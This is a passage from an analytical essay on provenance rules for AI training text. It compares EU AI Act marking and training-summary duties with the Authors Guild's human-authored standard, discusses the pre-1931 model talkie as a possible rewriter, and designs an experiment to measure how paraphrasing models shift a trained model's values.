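Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark the output so that software can identify it as machine-made. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. Providers don't have to mark output when the system only helps with standard editing, or when it doesn't substantially alter the user's text or its meaning.

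The European Commission (2026) explained these exceptions in guidelines published in July. Grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation need no mark, but summaries and "paraphrasing or rewriting text that changes style, structure and meaning" do.

It is unclear whether a faithful paraphrase needs a mark. That example covers changes to style, structure *and* meaning, but the guidelines' general definition covers material changes that affect meaning, style *or* intent. A version of the library article that kept every claim but rewrote every sentence would probably need a mark under the definition but might not under the example. The Commission wants providers to judge such cases individually.

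A provenance rule shouldn't copy the exception for translation, because a model chooses every word of a machine translation. Mohamed and colleagues found that news articles lost facts when models repeatedly translated them out of English and back.

Text that a developer generates only for training may not need a mark. The guidelines exclude output that passes only between machines and is never seen by a person. The Commission's examples are anti-spam signals and messages between AI agents, which don't settle whether the exclusion covers training data, but a synthetic corpus that goes straight into training seems to fit the description. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026), which appeared before the guidelines, used synthetic data generation as one of two cases to argue that labeling output after it is generated isn't enough to comply with Article 50(2).

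A developer also can't treat an unmarked web page as human-written. Companies don't have to mark text that their systems generated before August 2026, and translations and polished drafts can remain unmarked. A mark doesn't have to record where the text came from or how it has changed.

A separate part of the AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the data they trained a model on, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). In Section 2.5, on synthetic data, a company must disclose whether it trained the model directly on another model's output. It must name the other model if it is on the market, and otherwise give some information about it. Companies that keep training a model must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change.

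This should show outsiders which rewriter a developer used, but not how much text it produced. Companies don't have to disclose the mix of their data, and they report the total amount of text only as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. An update with one paraphrase per article could therefore look the same as one with 350 synthetic tokens for every source token.

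Section 2.5 also leaves out the use of models "to clean or enrich data". The Commission's examples include writing descriptions of images, but replacing a reporter's sentences would be hard to describe as "enrichment". Public datasets are another gap. Niklaus and colleagues released 486 billion tokens of rewritten web text, and a company that trained on them would report them under public datasets, where it has to identify a large dataset but not the model that rewrote the text.

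The Authors Guild's *Human Authored FAQ* sets a much stricter standard for books that the Guild, an American writers' organization, certifies as human-written. An author may use a tool that corrects spelling and grammar word by word, but a book is ineligible if a model has rewritten full sentences or added more than a trivial amount of text. The FAQ allows AI for outlining only "at a very high level", whereas the Guild's announcement of the program's expansion allowed AI for any purpose other than generating text.

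These standards would treat the same edit quite differently:

| What a model did to a human text | EU marking | EU training summary | Authors Guild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected the spelling | No mark | Probably not reported | Allowed |
| Translated it | No mark | Probably reported | Not allowed |
| Paraphrased every sentence faithfully | Unclear, and perhaps exempt if used only for training | Reported | Not allowed |
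| Summarized it | Mark, unless used only for training | Reported | Not allowed |

The Guild's standard is close to the human-words rule, and Article 50(2) is closer to the same-meaning rule. Neither addresses how a text affects a model trained on it, because both exist to stop people from being misled about what they are reading.

A developer may find the Guild's enforcement method more useful than its definition. The Guild says it knows of no truly reliable test for AI-generated text, so it verifies authors' identities, has them sign a license agreement and can take legal action if they lied. A developer could sign similar contracts with the writers of its sources, which would be practical for a few hundred commissioned reports but not for a web crawl.

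### A rewriter from before chatbots

A rewriter trained only on text from before generative AI would produce machine-written words, but no chatbot would have shaped them. The best-documented attempt at such a model is talkie, which has 13 billion weights and is described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and they know of no larger model of its kind.

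To turn the model into an assistant, Levine and colleagues took pairs of instructions and responses from old books with a regular structure, including etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. This fits the purpose of a human-text restriction well, because it teaches a model to respond to requests without training it on a modern chatbot's answers.

Talkie still wasn't a good conversation partner, so the researchers used modern models to train it further. They gave talkie tasks such as summarizing a document, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its responses, and trained it toward the ones Claude preferred. Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.6 hold conversations with talkie and trained talkie on the best ones.

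A human-words rule based only on who wrote the training text would not account for the judge's influence. Claude Sonnet wrote none of the responses it judged, but its judgments determined which of them talkie learned to imitate. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of feedback inevitably makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. After this training, a smaller version was "speaking in listicles". In *Introducing talkie*, a post on his blog about the release, Willison (2026) concludes that the base model meets his standard for a model trained only on licensed or out-of-copyright text but that the chat model "isn't entirely pure".

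Some later material also remained in the pretraining text. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents that seemed to contain it, but the smaller version still had information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency. The larger one also has some details of the Second World War and the United Nations. Wrong dates and modern introductions to old books can let later text through.

Even transcribing scanned pages of old books with software can add modern claims. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on text from conventional transcription software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Transcription systems based on modern AI are more accurate, but in their experiments these systems inserted modern facts. That is a good reason for a provenance rule to be stricter than the EU template about models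 that "clean" data.

Levine and colleagues plan to build better filters and their own transcription system for historical text. They also hope to use their historical base models as judges instead of Claude.

They don't report using talkie to paraphrase anything, and it would probably be a poor rewriter for current news. In 1930, a "computer" usually meant a person who did calculations, so talkie might paraphrase a sentence about the town's only public computers as saying that the library employs the town's only public clerks. It also reflects the values of its sources, so its paraphrases would carry a pre-1931 outlook instead of a chatbot's.

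A model trained on text up to 2021 would be a better choice because it would know what public computers are, its attitudes would be much less dated, and its sources would contain very little chatbot writing. It would still become outdated, but more slowly in the ways that matter for paraphrasing.

The rewriting model might not have to be large. Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages with Gemma 3 models of five sizes and trained new models on the results. With one type of rewriting prompt, the new models averaged 13.80 on benchmarks when the rewriter had 270 million weights, 15.31 when it had 1 billion and 14.76 when it had 27 billion. A more complicated prompt worked best with a rewriter of 4 billion weights. These scores measure general ability rather than knowledge of particular documents, and Han and colleagues found that a larger rewriter helped with long stories. Still, the scores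 suggest that a developer wouldn't need a pre-chatbot model as capable as today's best.

A rewriter also only needs to paraphrase, so it might not need the stage for which talkie's makers used Claude. People could paraphrase a thousand 25-word sentences in about 42 hours, at 600 words an hour, and a developer could fine-tune the old model on those pairs. Nobody seems to have tried this, so it is unclear whether a thousand examples would be enough.

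### Designing the test

The measured-influence rule needs a way to measure a rewriter's effect on values. No published experiment seems to give the same human sources to rewriters with different leanings, train copies of one model on their paraphrases, and compare the copies' values.

Niklaus and colleagues come close to the right setup. Models from six families, each with about 1 billion weights, rewrote web pages, and the researchers used the results to train new models of identical design. But they scored the new models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge and ability, with no questions about values, and trained them from scratch instead of updating an existing model. Gisler and colleagues measured a preference and included a neutral rewriter as a control, but the preference was about animals, and they always used the same model as rewriter and student.

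A fuller test would start with one model and, say, 200 human-written news reports of 300 words each, all about events after the model's cutoff. The developer would commission the reports from known writers and train separate copies of the model:

| Run | Training text about the new events | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated originals | The 200 reports, many times | The effect of the reports and of training itself |
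| Masked originals | The same reports with different words hidden each time | How much a model can learn without new wording |
| Human paraphrases | 24 versions of each report, written by people | The effect of varied wording without a rewriter |
| Rewriter A | 24 versions of each report by a model with one leaning | The effect of A's paraphrases |
| Rewriter B | 24 versions of each report by a model with the opposite leaning | The effect of B's paraphrases |

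All the runs would use the same replay data and training settings, and about the same amount of computation. The settings should match those the developer plans to use for real updates, because subliminal learning can depend on details such as how many weights training adjusts.

Human paraphrases would be the most expensive part of the test. At 600 words an hour, the 1.44 million words would take 2,400 hours and cost $48,000 at $20 an hour. A developer could afford that for a test it could use to compare many rewriters.

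Each copy would then answer two sets of questions. The first would measure closed-book accuracy on the reports, and the second would cover values on subjects that the reports don't mention. If none of the reports concerns crime, for example, the second set could include a question about how severely courts should punish burglary. A question about library budgets would be a poor choice, because the copies could repeat opinions from the reports.

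Chatbots often avoid taking sides on such questions. *PoliticsBench* (2026) offers one way around this by putting models through a role-played political dilemma in several stages and having another model judge how clearly they commit to a position. The judging model has leanings too, but they shouldn't affect the comparison much if it scores every copy in the same way. For a base model, the researcher could instead compare the probabilities it assigns to fixed answers.

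The run on repeated originals is necessary because almost any training can change a model's answers about values. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes models whose answers to many political questions changed noticeably after they were trained to like sports teams from either the American South or the coasts. This may be largely because the training taught them to express opinions at all, whereas the original model denied having any. Without a comparison run, a researcher could easily mistake such a change for the rewriter's influence.

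The two rewriters should differ in their leanings and as little else as possible. However, their wording might also differ in how familiar it is to the model being trained, the student. *From Weeks to Hours* (2026) measures this with a "rephrasing loss", which is lower when the rewriter's wording is more predictable to the student. Students learned best from the rewriters with the lowest loss, and the paper warns that unfamiliar wording could damage a student's existing abilities. If A's wording were much less familiar than B's, the copies might differ for that reason alone.

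The simplest solution is probably to fine-tune two copies of the same model as rewriters, one on opinion articles with one leaning and the other on articles with the opposite leaning. The researcher should do this twice, first with a relative of the model being updated and then with an unrelated model, because traits seem to pass more easily between related models.

### A worked example

Suppose the value score is the percentage of answers that favor harsher sentences for criminals. Rewriter A scores 30 and rewriter B scores 70. These are invented results for the copies, leaving out random variation:

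| Run | Closed-book accuracy | Value score |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 5% | 50 |
| Repeated originals | 20% | 54 |
| Masked originals | 55% | 54 |
| Human paraphrases | 50% | 54 |
| Rewriter A | 52% | 55 |
| Rewriter B | 52% | 59 |

A researcher who had only tested rewriter A would see the score rise from 50 to 55 and might conclude that A's leaning had pushed the model toward harsher sentences. In this example, A's leaning pulled the other way, but other effects outweighed it. Training on the reports added 4 points whatever their wording, and something common to both rewriters added another 3. A's own leaning subtracted 2 points, and B's added 2:

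A: 50 + 4 + 3 − 2 = 55

B: 50 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 59

Subtracting one total from the other removes the starting score, the effect of training and the effect common to both rewriters. The remaining 4 points come from the difference between A and B.

In a real experiment, the researcher would see only the totals, but the subtraction would still work if the effects roughly add up. Equal closed-book accuracy between the copies would make this more plausible, because if one had learned far more than the other, the reports themselves might have affected its values more.

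The result also gives an estimate of *a*, the rewriter's share of influence in the earlier model of repeated updates. In that model, two rewriters working from the same human text produce models that differ by a times the difference between the rewriters:

a = (59 − 55)/(70 − 30) = 0.1

A habit that all modern chatbots share wouldn't show up in the gap between A and B. To look for one, the researcher would compare the average of the two rewriter runs, 57, with the 54 from human paraphrases. The 3-point difference might come from a shared habit, but this is weaker evidence, because people and models also differ in how much they vary the text, and the people who wrote the paraphrases have their own leanings.

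If the gap is real, the researcher could test whether it came from changed claims or from wording by discarding every paraphrase that fails a strict check of meaning and training both copies again. To keep the runs comparable, a passage should stay in only if both rewriters' versions pass. If the gap disappears, a rule requiring paraphrases to keep the original meaning would probably have been enough to prevent it. If the gap remains, the leaning was probably transmitted by wording that passed the check.

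The test should also include questions whose answers aren't in the reports, such as why the council closed the library. If a copy's output is "to save money", with no sign of doubt, the guess came either from the rewriter's text or from the copy itself, and the run on human paraphrases would help show which. These questions would catch some false claims that a test of values alone would miss.

Random variation makes a single pair of runs unreliable. Suppose the value scores of copies trained on the same kind of text have a standard deviation of 2 points. The gap between two single copies would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so a gap of 4 could easily be due to chance. With eight copies per rewriter, each trained on fresh paraphrases, the standard error of the gap between the two averages would be 1 point, and a gap of 4 would be fairly convincing.

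A test that finds no gap is informative only if it could have found one. The researcher should therefore add a rewriter explicitly instructed to favor harsh sentences, as Gisler and colleagues did with dolphins. If even that rewriter produced no gap, the value questions might be too insensitive.

Even if the test worked and the average gap between A and B was zero, eight copies per rewriter would leave a margin of about 2 points either way, so *a* could still be as high as 0.05. Under the earlier model, a fixed rewriter with that much influence would leave the updated model half an update behind human views after ten updates. A developer using the measured-influence rule would have to decide beforehand whether to accept that much influence or pay for more runs to rule it out.
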